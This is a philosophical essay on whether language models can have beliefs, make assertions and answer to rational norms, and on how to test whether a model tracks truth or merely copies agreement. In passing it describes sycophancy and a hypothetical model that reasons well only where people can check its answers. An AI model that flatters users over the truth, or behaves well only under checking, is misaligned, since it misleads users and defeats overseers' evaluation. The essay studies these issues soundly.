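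The second premise assumes that training determines what a model's states are for. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) explain why many philosophers accept this kind of assumption. Suppose that flies cause a certain state in a frog's brain, and that bees sometimes cause it too. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would represent "fly or bee", and the frog could never be mistaken. These philosophers therefore say that the state represents what it has the function of detecting, and that it got this function through selection. If evolution selected it for detecting flies, it is in error when a bee triggers it. Training similarly selects among a model's internal states, by keeping whatever improves the model's score.

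Millière and Buckner also warn against inferring that a model can do nothing but predict tokens just because it was trained to predict them. Hofweber and colleagues don't make this mistake, since they allow that a pre-trained model may represent a great deal and deny only that its representations are defective when they are false.

But their argument depends on where functions come from. Millière and Buckner note that designers' intentions might also give an artificial system its functions. A slow clock is defective because its maker meant it to tell the time. If a developer pre-trained a model to be a source of facts, perhaps its states were supposed to be true from the start.

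Hofweber and colleagues describe three ways to add truth to a model's standard. Purpose plays a similar role in the first, in which developers train a model on text they chose because it is true. Text that is true by luck isn't enough. If a developer copied a library at random and every book happened to be accurate, the model's states would still only have the function of predicting the books. Developers can also fine-tune a model with ratings that reward truthful answers, or connect it to a camera so that its states respond to what is in front of the camera. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models "might well have beliefs", and say it is unclear exactly what is required.

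### Ratings and automatic checks

They also raise an objection to their own argument. Human raters reward what they believe to be true. Suppose raters score answers to 1,000 questions about trains and are wrong about 50 of them. A model that always gave the true answer would be rewarded 950 times, while one that always gave the answer the raters believed would be rewarded 1,000 times. Wherever the truth and the raters' opinion differ, training favours the opinion. So it seems that the function of the model's states is to match what raters believe, and that a state which reproduces a rater's mistake is working perfectly.

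Hofweber and colleagues point out that perception raises a similar problem. A camera connects a model only to how things look, and philosophers have long asked whether human eyes connect people to anything more. If the gap between how things look and how they are prevented a state from having truth as its standard, people might not have beliefs either.

A person who misreads a station board misses her train whether or not anyone notices the mistake, but a model that gets a high rating for a wrong answer keeps its reward unless somebody discovers the rater's error.

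A better reply appeals to the purpose of the ratings. If developers ask raters to reward true answers, a rater who learned that she had rewarded a false one would want to change her score. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that fine-tuning on human preferences can select internal states for their contribution to factual accuracy. On this view, the 50 mistaken ratings are errors in the selection process, and the states do not have the function of matching them. The view is right only if a state gets its function from the purpose of the rewards rather than from the rewards that training actually gave.

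Automatic checks avoid much of this difficulty. Suppose a model has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, and a program checks its answer by multiplying them. The answer 83 and 97 earns the reward because 83 × 97 = 8,051, and would earn it even if everyone believed that 8,051 was prime. Here training favours the truth over opinion wherever they differ. If selection can give a model's states the function of being true, this kind of training is a good candidate for doing so.

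The objection still applies if the people who wrote the answers or the tests made a mistake. Rewarding a correct answer also doesn't guarantee that any state inside the model represents the claim that 83 divides 8,051. The reward may only have strengthened a procedure that finds factors.

Another problem is that functions are specific. A frog's fly detector has no function concerning the weather. Similarly, training on arithmetic might make truth the standard for a model's states about numbers but not for its states about trains. The standard would be more likely to extend to trains if the model used the same mechanism to separate true from false on every subject.

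The evidence for such a mechanism is mixed. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) describes experiments in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of internal activity in two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. By changing this activity, Marks and Tegmark could make the models treat false statements as true. But Millière and Buckner report that when Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested other methods of reading truth from a model's internal activity, the methods did worse than chance on negations of the statements used to develop them. Those methods had probably detected something that was only correlated with truth in the original statements.

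### How strongly a model believes something

If a model's states are supposed to be true, they are also supposed to be consistent, because two contradictory beliefs can't both be true. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this requirement doesn't apply to a pre-trained model. Unlike the world people learn from, the text the model learns from contains many contradictions, so a model that reproduces the text faithfully should contain them too.

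To apply the same reasoning to credences, they need a way to say how strongly a model believes a claim *p*. They start from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible replies to the question "Is it the case that *p*?" Let as(*p*) be the total probability of all the replies that assent, such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more", and let ds(*p*) be the total for all the replies that dissent. The model's credence in *p* is then:

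cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

Suppose *p* is the claim that the 9:10 train is running. The model assents with probability 0.50 and dissents with probability 0.25. The remaining 0.25 covers replies that do neither, such as saying that it can't see live timetables. Its credence in *p* is 0.50 / 0.75, or about 0.67. The probability of assent alone would understate its credence, because it would count every noncommittal reply against *p*.

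Now suppose we ask the same model whether the train is *not* running, and its credence in that claim is 0.50. The two credences add up to about 1.17, so they are incoherent. The definition allows this because Hofweber and colleagues treat coherence as a norm that a model can break. According to the accuracy argument, incoherent credences could always be closer to the truth. That is a reason to follow the norm only if the credences are supposed to be accurate.

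A model fine-tuned for truthfulness that has credences of 0.67 and 0.50 is therefore answerable to the norm and fails it. A pre-trained model with the same credences has broken no norm, and one whose credences happened to add up to 1 would still be arational. (In practice it is hard to tell why a fine-tuned model is incoherent, because it has also learned from inconsistent text.)

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, points out a weakness in this measure. When a model has goals other than reporting the truth, such as sparing someone's feelings, the probabilities show what it is likely to say, which may not be what it believes. Suppose a user writes that she is terrified of missing her mother's operation and then asks whether the train is running. If raters have rewarded reassuring answers, the probability of "yes" may rise even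 though the model's representation of the train hasn't changed.

Hofweber and colleagues accept that their definition doesn't work for models that can lie, because it measures only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers. According to Millière and Buckner, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street raise the more general problem of how to get from the probability of some words to a credence in the claim they express. Fine-tuning makes this harder, because when ratings also reward helpfulness or elegance, the model's answers are a less direct guide to its credences.

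Hofweber and colleagues also deny that the usual rule for learning from evidence applies to present language models, because they don't see what would count as evidence for a system without perception. Yet they count what people learn from each other in conversation as evidence, and a user who pastes this morning's timetable into a chat seems to be telling the model something. Their argument implies that a standard of truth and coherence applies to some models, but it doesn't yet cover the epistemic "should", which depends on the evidence.

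### From belief to means

Hofweber and colleagues leave intentions and desires for later work, so they don't say whether their argument extends to judgements about means. It extends easily to simple claims. If a model can have beliefs about trains, it can believe that the train is the most reliable way to arrive by ten, and this belief is defective if the car is more reliable. The argument is harder to extend to cases where the correct answer is disputed. If raters favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, training will reward that answer, but we can't tell from the ratings whether it is correct.

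The norm of taking the means to one's goals applies only to something that has goals. Millière and Buckner describe Patrick Butlin's proposal that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose actions that help achieve a goal over several steps. They think many systems built on language models arguably meet this condition. Butlin's account of desire is more demanding, because it requires a system to use its goals in practical reasoning and to acquire a coherent set of them through learning. Most of these systems get their goals from designers, so they do not have desires like a person's.

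Suppose Ana asks such a system to get her to the gates by ten, and it books a bus that arrives at eleven. Korsgaard's problem about goals arises here too, because if the system's goal is whatever it ends up doing, it made no mistake. Ben's plan from the night before gave him a goal he could fail to pursue. Ana's instruction might also give the booking system such a goal, if training rewarded it for carrying out instructions. Booking the late bus would then be a failure by a standard set in the system's training.

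The argument is stronger for means than for belief in one respect, because automatic checks can select directly for success. But these checks select for effective action, which a system might achieve without representing any claim about means, as a cyclist can keep her balance without knowing how she does it. A person can comply with Broome's version of the norm by giving up the goal, but a system that can't abandon an instruction can comply only by taking the means.

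Fleig-Goldstein treats rationality as a relation between a strategy, a goal and an environment. An experimenter can specify the goal and score a model's choice of means without deciding whether the goal is the model's own. But we can score almost anything against a chosen goal, including how often a chess player touches her nose, so the score doesn't show that the model is answerable to the standard.

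### Borrowed meaning

Several philosophers think of language models as similar to railway maps. When a map is wrong, somebody should correct it, but the people who drew it made the mistake. On this view, people use a model's outputs within human norms, but the model does not participate in those norms.

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) compare two ways a person can answer a question, by interpreting written sources or by prompting a model and interpreting its output. They call the model's output sound if an ideally well-informed person could use reliable sources to reach every conclusion the first person draws from it, and otherwise they say the model is hallucinating.

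Suppose reliable sources support the claim that a train leaves at 9:10 but don't mention a platform. If the model adds that it leaves from platform 4, that is a hallucination on this definition, even if it is true. If the sources all contain the same mistake about the time and the model repeats it, its output is sound but false. The benchmark is therefore what people could conclude, and any connection with the truth comes through them. Floridi and colleagues say that a model's apparent grasp of meaning derives from human experience and human norms.

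Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, go further and argue that a model's outputs have no meaning. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees that the outputs are literally meaningless, but thinks that users engage in a kind of make-believe in which the outputs mean something, and that users can gain real knowledge this way. A meaningless sentence can't be false, so on either view a model's outputs could not literally be false.

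Leighton replies in *Do LLMs Speak?* that maps and diagrams have no intentions either, yet they have content because people draw conclusions from them, challenge them and correct them. Model outputs can have content for the same reason. Millière and Buckner describe another reply, based on the theory that words refer to things through a chain of earlier uses. People can refer to someone they know almost nothing about because they picked up the name from others, and a model's words might similarly inherit their reference from the training text.

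These replies provide a standard for the outputs, but they don't show that the model itself is answerable to it. Hofweber and colleagues could accept that a model borrows all its meanings, since their argument concerns what its internal states are for. People borrow most of their words too, and their beliefs can still be false. Floridi and colleagues would answer that people also have experience of the world, whereas a model has access to it only through what people have written. This point is strong for models that learn only from text, but weaker for a model connected to a camera or one rewarded only when its programs run successfully.

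### Accountability

Leighton grants that language models are *norm-sensitive*, meaning their outputs follow norms and change in response to correction. If a user points out that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, a model will typically apologise and agree. But in a new conversation it may say Sydney again. Leighton concludes that models are not *norm-responsible*, because they don't recognise a claim as their own and accept an obligation to defend or withdraw it. He doesn't think it is enough for a model to write out its reasoning or retrieve text from earlier conversations, because it doesn't treat that text as a commitment. He thinks the commitments belong to the people who develop, deploy and use the model.

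Fleig-Goldstein similarly distinguishes conforming to a norm from adhering to it. A driver who breaks the speed limit can still be committed to obeying it, and therefore accountable to it, as long as she accepts criticism and tries to do better. A system that merely conforms may have no commitment to the limit even if it never breaks it.

Fleig-Goldstein also offers a test of commitment that doesn't require anyone to identify beliefs inside the system. The test is whether the system can change its method when its limits change, so that it still performs as well as those limits allow. For example, someone who usually adds up long bills in her head might start writing the figures down when she is tired. He argues that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for commitment. An AI system could in principle have it, so an accountability requirement need not exclude machines.

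Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, apply a requirement of this kind to assertion, the act of stating that something is so. They argue that anything capable of assertion must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and must be open to sanction by those it deals with. Like Hofweber and colleagues, they think fine-tuning makes a difference. In their view, models that have only been pre-trained don't meet the first requirement, and models fine-tuned for correctness may meet it, but even fine-tuned models fail the second.

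According to Williams and Bayne, Butlin and Viebahn hold that a speaker can be sanctioned only if other people keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that users press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. Users keep track of its accuracy and it responds to them, but nothing is bad for a thermometer, so Butlin and Viebahn deny that it can be sanctioned or make assertions. They see little reason to think that present chatbots are conscious or care about anything, so they think losing credibility isn't bad for a chatbot either.

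A defender of Hofweber and colleagues could reply that a believer doesn't have to be accountable to anyone. A toddler who thinks the moon is following her car has a false belief, although nobody would hold her responsible for it. On this view, the accountability theorists have described what it takes to be a responsible speaker, which is more than it takes to have a belief.

They could answer that this makes answerability too easy. A thermometer that reads five degrees too high is also defective, and its maker intended it to be accurate. Something must distinguish a false belief from a faulty reading. Hofweber and colleagues say that belief is a special kind of representation with truth as its standard, but a thermometer reading could also be described as a representation that is supposed to be true. To exclude the thermometer, they need to say more about what kind of representation a belief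 is and whether a language model has that kind.

### Assertion without belief

Some philosophers think a model's statements could be answerable to a standard even if the model has no beliefs. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses a position of this sort, which grants that a model can't believe or intend anything and calls what it does "quasi-assertion". The question would then be whether quasi-assertion passes on knowledge in a fundamentally different way from assertion. If an airport employee makes an assertion when she announces a gate change over a loudspeaker, one might ask why a computer that makes the same announcement does not.

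In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever suggest that theories of assertion rely too heavily on features specific to humans, and that a more abstract theory could include machines. Williams and Bayne doubt this, because Cappelen and Dever don't supply such a theory or show that it would be better than existing ones.

Another suggestion is that a chatbot speaks for somebody else. If a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, the request she makes is really his. Williams and Bayne object that an ordinary chatbot conversation has no obvious equivalent of the father, since nobody has chosen or approved what the chatbot says. And if the chatbot is free to interpret what somebody else thinks, as a spokesperson is, it needs the abilities that critics say it lacks.

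Williams and Bayne prefer to say that chatbots make *proto-assertions*. When a parent asks a toddler what she did today and she answers "zoo!", she is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, though she may only partly understand the word and have little idea what her listener knows. They argue that chatbots, too, have some of the abilities assertion requires and have others only in part. If they are right, being answerable to the norms of assertion may be a matter of degree, though some philosophers insist that a speech act has either happened or not.

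Williams and Bayne also think it plausible that chatbots implicitly encode the norms of assertion, since the chatbots' behaviour largely fits those norms. Zheng, Cao and colleagues tested something close to this in *Assertion and Belief* (2026), giving 12 models sentences like Moore's "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The models usually recognised that it makes no sense for a speaker, Robin, to assert such a sentence. They accepted it much more often when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding a comment of her own. The increase averaged 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 when they didn't, compared with 6 and 15 for an ordinary sentence. This suggests that the models were responding to what Robin was doing as well as to the words.

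The researchers then asked the models what a speaker could say in various situations and, separately, what situation a speaker might be in, given what she had said. The two sets of answers didn't match. When a speaker had evidence of rain but believed it wasn't raining, the models answered that she could say only that it wasn't raining. But when given the Moorean sentence, they answered that such a speaker might have said it. Moore's name appeared in more than 89% of some models' written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models seem to have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. Since the experiment concerned what Robin could say, a model could have passed it perfectly without being bound by the same requirement in its own statements.

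## How could tracking a standard be told apart from reproducing agreement?

The models that Zheng and colleagues tested usually recognised Moore's paradox, but many people have written about it, so the models may have been reproducing text from their training data. The same doubt applies when a model picks the train as the surest way to arrive by ten. To remove this doubt, researchers need questions on which following the standard and copying people lead to different answers.

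Suppose two models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about trains, and the answer most people would give is right on 900 of them. One model always gives that answer. The other works out each answer from the timetable and is right 90% of the time, both on the questions most people get right and on those they get wrong.

| | 900 questions most people get right | 100 questions most people get wrong | Total correct |
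|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the majority | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Follows the standard with 90% reliability | 810 | 90 | 900 |

The model that tracks the standard and the model that reproduces agreement both score 90%, so overall accuracy can't distinguish them, but their answers to the 100 questions that most people get wrong can. Researchers also need to look at the 900 questions that most people get right, because a model that always contradicted the majority would get all of the 100 right and all of the 900 wrong.

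A real model might copy people on some questions and follow the standard on others. If it applied the standard to a random 30% of the questions and copied the majority on the rest, it would correctly answer about 27 of the 100 questions that most people get wrong, and its total would still be about 900. Those 100 questions are often hard, so a score of 60 on them could come from a model that always follows the standard but often makes mistakes in applying it. It could also come from a model that follows the standard two-thirds of the time, with 90% reliability, and copies the majority otherwise.

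### Copying experts

A model could also do well on the 100 questions by copying better sources. Suppose railway engineers have published answers to all 1,000 questions and are right on 90% of each group. A model that copied the engineers would get the same scores as the model that follows the standard.

Researchers can separate copying experts from following the standard only by using questions whose correct answers nobody had recorded when developers trained the model. Questions that the engineers got wrong could work, since a model that copied the engineers would repeat their mistakes. But once someone discovers those mistakes and publishes the corrections, a later model can copy the corrections.

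In some subjects these questions are easy to produce. Almost certainly nobody has ever multiplied two 12-digit numbers chosen at random, and a program can check the result. Researchers can also invent a railway, write its timetable and calculate which route is most likely to arrive by ten. Questions such as how far a jury should believe a new witness are much harder, because researchers would have to ask experts for the answer. They could then mistake a model that had improved on the experts for one that was wrong.

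Copying experts is often sensible, because a reliable source's word is a kind of evidence. People believe most of what they know about medicine because doctors told them. The difference between copying experts and tracking a standard matters when the experts are wrong or have said nothing.

### The facsimile problem

Researchers who study moral judgement face a similar difficulty, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of assessing whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), the problem arises because nothing in a model's architecture guarantees that the process that produces a moral answer resembles the reasoning in that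 answer. A model might write several paragraphs weighing a patient's wishes against her family's, yet have reached its verdict in some other way.

Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the paper, told his university's news service, "You can perform well but not understand" (UAB Reporter, 2026). He doesn't believe current AI systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

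*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the facsimile problem a little differently, as the possibility that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. But a model could have stable commitments without reasoning, if it held firmly to views it had copied, and it could also reason afresh each time and keep reaching different conclusions.

Moral competence also requires more than tracking a standard. A pocket calculator gives correct answers to sums nobody has done before, although it doesn't add as a child does. If a model's judgements about trains were right even on questions that the majority and the experts got wrong, and on questions nobody had answered, it would be tracking the standard however it reached them. The process still matters as evidence, because researchers can test only a few questions and want to know how the model will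 answer the rest.

Moral questions pose a further difficulty because they have no agreed list of correct answers, whereas researchers can check claims about trains against the timetable. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* mentions a method that scores how well a model identifies, weighs and combines the morally relevant features of a case, using ethicists as the baseline. A model that had copied ethicists might score very well.

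### Tests and their weaknesses

The most direct test uses questions on which the consensus is wrong. However, the corrections to well-known mistakes are usually well known too. Many people believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, but many web pages say that it isn't, so a model that gives the right answer may just be repeating those pages. Less famous mistakes make better tests but are harder to find, and once researchers publish a list of them, the list may end up in the training text of later models.

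May told UAB Reporter that models have learned the answers to the moral test questions that experts have devised, along with the commentary on them. To avoid this problem, his group recommends questions that are new to the models. Its paper includes one about artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

But a new question may closely resemble an old one. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, pair each of 214 arithmetic word problems with a variant that has the same structure but a different story and numbers. They ask a model to write down the general function behind the original problem and apply it to the numbers in the variant. This separates finding the rule from doing the arithmetic, but the model could still have learned a pattern that works only for problems of this kind. Barman and colleagues warn that some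 tests described as using unfamiliar material may stay close to the training text.

Researchers can also change the goal or the evidence and see whether the answer changes as it should. Ben should drive if being late costs him £100, but take the train if it costs him more than £150. A model that follows the standard should change its advice once the cost passes £150, but not because Ben is wearing a different coat. Haas and colleagues recommend something similar for moral questions. It matters whether a man is deceiving his wife to surprise her with a party, but not which day he does it.

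A model can't pass this kind of test by repeating a remembered answer. But its training text also shows that people often choose the more reliable option when more is at stake. A model that had learned only this tendency would favour the train more as the penalty rose, so researchers need to check that the model being tested switches at £150.

Changing the wording or format of a question shouldn't change the answer. According to UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a brief open response. This seems to count against the claim that models follow a standard, but failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a pre-trained model may be unable to answer in the required format and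 still assign a higher probability to the right answer. It also warns against holding models to standards that people wouldn't meet.

Another test is to have a confident user contradict a correct answer without giving a reason. A model that follows the evidence should keep its answer. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* explains that training models to match users' beliefs has led some of them to give answers that appeal to human evaluators rather than true ones, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

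Testing whether a model gives way to a confident user is difficult because the user may know something. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 that a train leaves at ten past nine, which is odds of 9 to 1, and a user insists that it doesn't. If users insist on this three times as often when the model is wrong as when it is right, the odds fall to 3 to 1, so the model's credence should fall to 0.75 and it should keep its answer. If they insist on it twenty times as often, the odds fall to 9 to 20, so the credence should fall to about 0.31 and the model should give way. A fair test therefore has to specify how reliable the user is. Even then, a model that copied the majority and never backed down would pass whenever the majority was right.

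Researchers can also look inside the model for a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes true statements from false ones, and Marks and Tegmark's experiments suggest they may find one. But if most people are right about 900 of 1,000 statements, a pattern that indicates what most people believe will also be a good guide to what is true. To find out whether the pattern indicates truth or popular belief, researchers have to test it on the 100 statements that most people get wrong.

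Inspection could be more useful if it showed how the model reached an answer. Researchers might find that a model combines the chance of arriving with the cost of each journey, and that altering one of these quantities inside the model changes its advice accordingly. This would help them predict its answers to new questions more than another long list of correct answers would.

### Inconsistent text

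Researchers can use consistency tests to find errors without knowing the correct answer. For example, they can ask a model whether a claim is true and, separately, whether it is false. If the model says yes both times, at least one of its answers is wrong.

Hofweber and colleagues explain why such a result is hard to interpret. They think a model fine-tuned for truthfulness ought to be consistent, but it first learned from text that contradicts itself. Suppose half the pages about a station give its opening year as 1852 and half give 1854. If a model agrees with each year when asked about it separately, its answers alone don't show whether it is failing to meet a standard of rationality or has learned its text faithfully.

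Hofweber and colleagues propose training a new model from scratch on partly artificial text whose consistency the researchers control. If the text contains no contradictions, it can't be the source of any contradictions in the model's answers. If the text contains a few, researchers can compare the model's inconsistency with the text's.

Doing this by removing the contradictions from ordinary text would be very difficult. Just 300 claims, each either true or false, allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. No known method can always determine quickly whether any of those combinations makes all the statements in a collection true.

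Hofweber and colleagues report that, in related experiments, a model's probabilities seem to track the amount of inconsistency in its training text. They take this as evidence that rational norms have some effect on the model, but a model that merely reproduced its text would show the same pattern. The evidence would be stronger if fine-tuning for truthfulness made a model more consistent than the text it had learned from. Even then, the model might have learned to copy a group of experts who rarely contradict one another.

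### Plus and quus

No finite set of test questions can exclude every alternative to the rule that researchers hope a model is following. Saul Kripke made a more general version of this point in his 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out his argument.

Suppose Ana has never added any number as large as 57, and someone asks her for 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic tells her that, given what she has always meant by "plus", she should have answered 5. He suggests that she has been following a different rule, called *quus*:

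- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

All of Ana's past answers fit both rules. The sceptic accepts that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, and that Ana remembers her past answers perfectly. He wants a fact about her that makes it true that she meant plus and not quus. That fact must also explain why she *ought* to answer 125, and not just why she does.

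Ana might reply that she would always have answered 125 if anyone had asked. Kripke discusses several problems with appealing to such a disposition. Some numbers are so long that she would die before finishing reading them, so she has no disposition to add them correctly. If she often forgets to carry a digit, she is disposed to give some wrong answers, and that doesn't make them correct. And a disposition only determines what she would say, whereas the sceptic asked what she should say.

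The quus puzzle resembles Goodman's grue puzzle, but it concerns which rule somebody is following rather than what the evidence supports about emeralds. For a language model, the rival rule could be to follow the timetable on the 1,000 test questions and give the majority's answer to everything else. A model following this rule could get a perfect score. Asking another 1,000 questions might expose it, but another rival rule would fit all 2,000 answers.

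In one respect, the problem is no worse for models than for people. Kripke's sceptic lets Ana cite any fact, including facts about her brain. If none of those facts would meet his challenge, it is hard to see how knowing all of a model's weights would help.

In practice, though, rules like quus are a more serious possibility for models. People who can add small numbers nearly always go on to add larger ones by the same method, apart from occasional slips. Barman and colleagues found that models trained on sums up to a certain length were almost perfect within that range and collapsed beyond it. They also examined six ways of improving performance on longer sums, many of which helped, but none prevented the collapse. A series of correct answers that would convince us that a child had learned to add is therefore weaker evidence about a model. (A person's mental arithmetic also breaks down on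 very long sums, so a fair comparison should allow both the person and the model to write down their working.)

On Kripke's own answer to the sceptic, we can say that Ana means plus if her answers agree with ours in enough cases. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues on similar grounds that a machine can match the patterns of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule involves taking part in a practice where others can evaluate and correct what you do. Barman and colleagues draw a narrower contrast between a speaker, who faces continuing correction, and a model under test, which faces only a fixed list of questions and answers. This is true of the test, but raters also correct models during training, and users correct them in conversation, even if those corrections don't carry over to the next conversation.

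Kripke's answer still leaves a difference between tracking a standard and reproducing agreement, because people also agree on ways of checking their answers. Most people might guess wrongly at a difficult sum and then accept the right answer when somebody works through it column by column. The majority can therefore be wrong by a standard that it accepts. So Ana may agree with everyone else without following the rule, and so may a model that always gives the majority's answer.

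### What people would endorse on reflection

Some questions may have no such method of checking. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on his own behalf) discusses extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. One of his examples is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Our existing moral practices may not determine a single correct answer, and different ways of developing them might lead to different conclusions. We might still want an AI system to develop them in the way we would endorse on reflection, because that way is ours. Carlsmith calls this human-like philosophy and contrasts it with science and mathematics, where he thinks it more likely that all rational beings would adopt similar methods.

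If Carlsmith is right, a good answer about pigs might neither track an independent standard nor reproduce existing agreement. People might change their minds after reflection, as some have about eating meat, so a model that gave today's majority view could be wrong. The right answer would depend on what people would think after reflection, and if they reached different conclusions, someone would have to decide whose reflection counts.

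This makes testing very difficult. Carlsmith notes that philosophers can observe where a consensus forms, but that this doesn't establish whether the consensus is right. Asking people may not settle a question either. He imagines an AI system that can predict how a person's answer will change depending on how it presents the question.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't undermine simple claims about trains, because people can settle disagreements about them by checking the timetable and the record of delays. Newcomb's problem and the choice of starting credences look more like the question about pigs, because people have thought about them carefully for decades and still disagree. Carlsmith suggests that ethics may not be the only part of philosophy without objectively correct answers, but leaves open how far this extends.

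He also distinguishes being capable of this kind of philosophy from being disposed to do it, and expects disposition to be the greater problem for advanced AI. Similarly, a model that gives the majority's answer to all 100 difficult questions of the 1,000 may be able to work out the right answers but have learned that raters prefer popular ones. Researchers could ask it what most people would say and, separately, what is correct. If its two answers differed on those 100 questions and agreed on the rest, it could tell the correct answer from the popular one, even if it normally gives the popular one.

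Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* describes Carl Shulman's proposal for handling questions whose answers nobody can check. Developers would build several superintelligent systems that form beliefs in different ways, find out which does best on questions whose answers people can check, and then ask that system the uncheckable ones. A reader of Forethought's newsletter endorsed the objection that the right way to reason about one kind of question may be wrong for the other. He suggested also asking whether the norms the systems follow are plausible in themselves.

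Kripke's problem strengthens this objection. One system might follow the evidence on every question, while another followed it only where people could check the answer and gave the popular view elsewhere. Training on automatically checked answers would reward both equally, because they would do equally well on the checkable questions. The developers would need some other reason to expect a system to reason the same way about questions that can't be checked.

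Scientists do sometimes have such a reason. The newsletter's author had given the example of stars that pass beyond the edge of the observable universe. Nobody can check that they continue to exist, but another reader replied that well-tested physics makes us confident that they do. Under that physics, the edge depends only on how fast information can travel towards us and how fast things are moving away, so crossing it makes no difference to the star. To make the same argument about a language model, researchers would need to understand how it reaches its answers well enough to show that the process stays the same when people can no longer check them.

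## What do experiments show about models' judgements of what to believe?

Researchers have been testing models on popular mistakes since 2022, when Lin and colleagues published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about myths and misconceptions. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) gives the example of one such myth, that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Plenty of people have written that it does, so a model that reproduces what people agree on should repeat the mistake, while one that follows the medical evidence should not. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) points out that making models larger did not fix the problem by itself. Newer models do much better, and on a revised version of the test they come close to the human score, but it is less clear how they do it.

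### Popular mistakes

In the revised version, from 2025, each question has one correct and one incorrect answer. Namjoo and colleagues took the 790 pairs of answers and gave a simple statistical classifier six measurements of each answer, including its length, the number of negative words in it and how much it hedges. The classifier had no access to the questions or to any facts about the world. It still sorted 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The count of negative words helped most, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without it. Questions about misconceptions often have answers such as "No, it doesn't", so a model could do fairly well just by favouring denials.

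The original multiple-choice version was even easier to exploit. In 2025, Turner and Kurzeja showed that a small classifier came close to the best models' accuracy without seeing the questions, by picking the odd one out and rejecting options that paraphrased each other. Lin and colleagues introduced the two-answer version in response. Chandak and colleagues then trained a small language model to choose between the two answers without the question, and it got 83% right. Some of that accuracy probably reflects knowledge, because someone who knows the medical facts can tell that "Cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis" is true without reading a question.

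Namjoo and colleagues also devised a way to clean such tests. Their procedure scores each pair of answers by how strongly its wording follows the overall pattern, such as having more negative words in the correct answer. It removes the highest-scoring pair, refits the classifier, and repeats this until the classifier's performance falls to a limit slightly above chance. It then restores any pairs it can without exceeding that limit. They measure performance as the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. Removing 314 of the 790 pairs lowered this probability from 0.715 to 0.528.

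The same fault is worse in some later tests. In HaluEval, models have to tell correct answers from invented ones. In its question-answering part, the invented answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, and the classifier scores 0.973. A model that always chose the shorter answer would appear to be very good at detecting false answers. HaluBench has the same problem because 10,000 of its 14,900 examples come from HaluEval. On MedHallu, a medical test, the classifier scores 0.821, and length accounts for only part of that.

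TruthfulQA has two other problems that cleaning up its wording doesn't fix. Its questions target popular mistakes, so a model that always contradicted popular opinion would do very well. The questions and answers have also been public since 2022, and *Social Reasoning in Machines* notes that such benchmarks assume models haven't seen them. Doctors' corrections are public too, so a high score shows that a model doesn't always repeat the popular mistake, but it may just be repeating the correction.

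Experimenters can avoid remembered answers by asking about events that happened after a model's training text ends. Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, suggest this for testing attempts to change what a model says about a fact, but they doubt that new facts are representative of older ones that people have long misunderstood. For example, a timetable published this morning can't be in the training text, but it is also too new for a misconception about it to have become popular.

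### When a user states a belief

A model might also copy the views of the person it is talking to. The evidence Hase and colleagues cite on this comes from old models. Xu and colleagues found in 2023 that models rejected some, but not all, of the false claims that users tried to persuade them of. Models may be responding to signs of how authoritative a writer is. This could be a rough way of following the evidence, since authoritative writers are often right. But people also defer to writers who merely sound authoritative, and a model could have picked up the habit from them. Wan and colleagues reported in 2024 that models often rely on poor signs of trustworthiness when they answer questions from retrieved documents.

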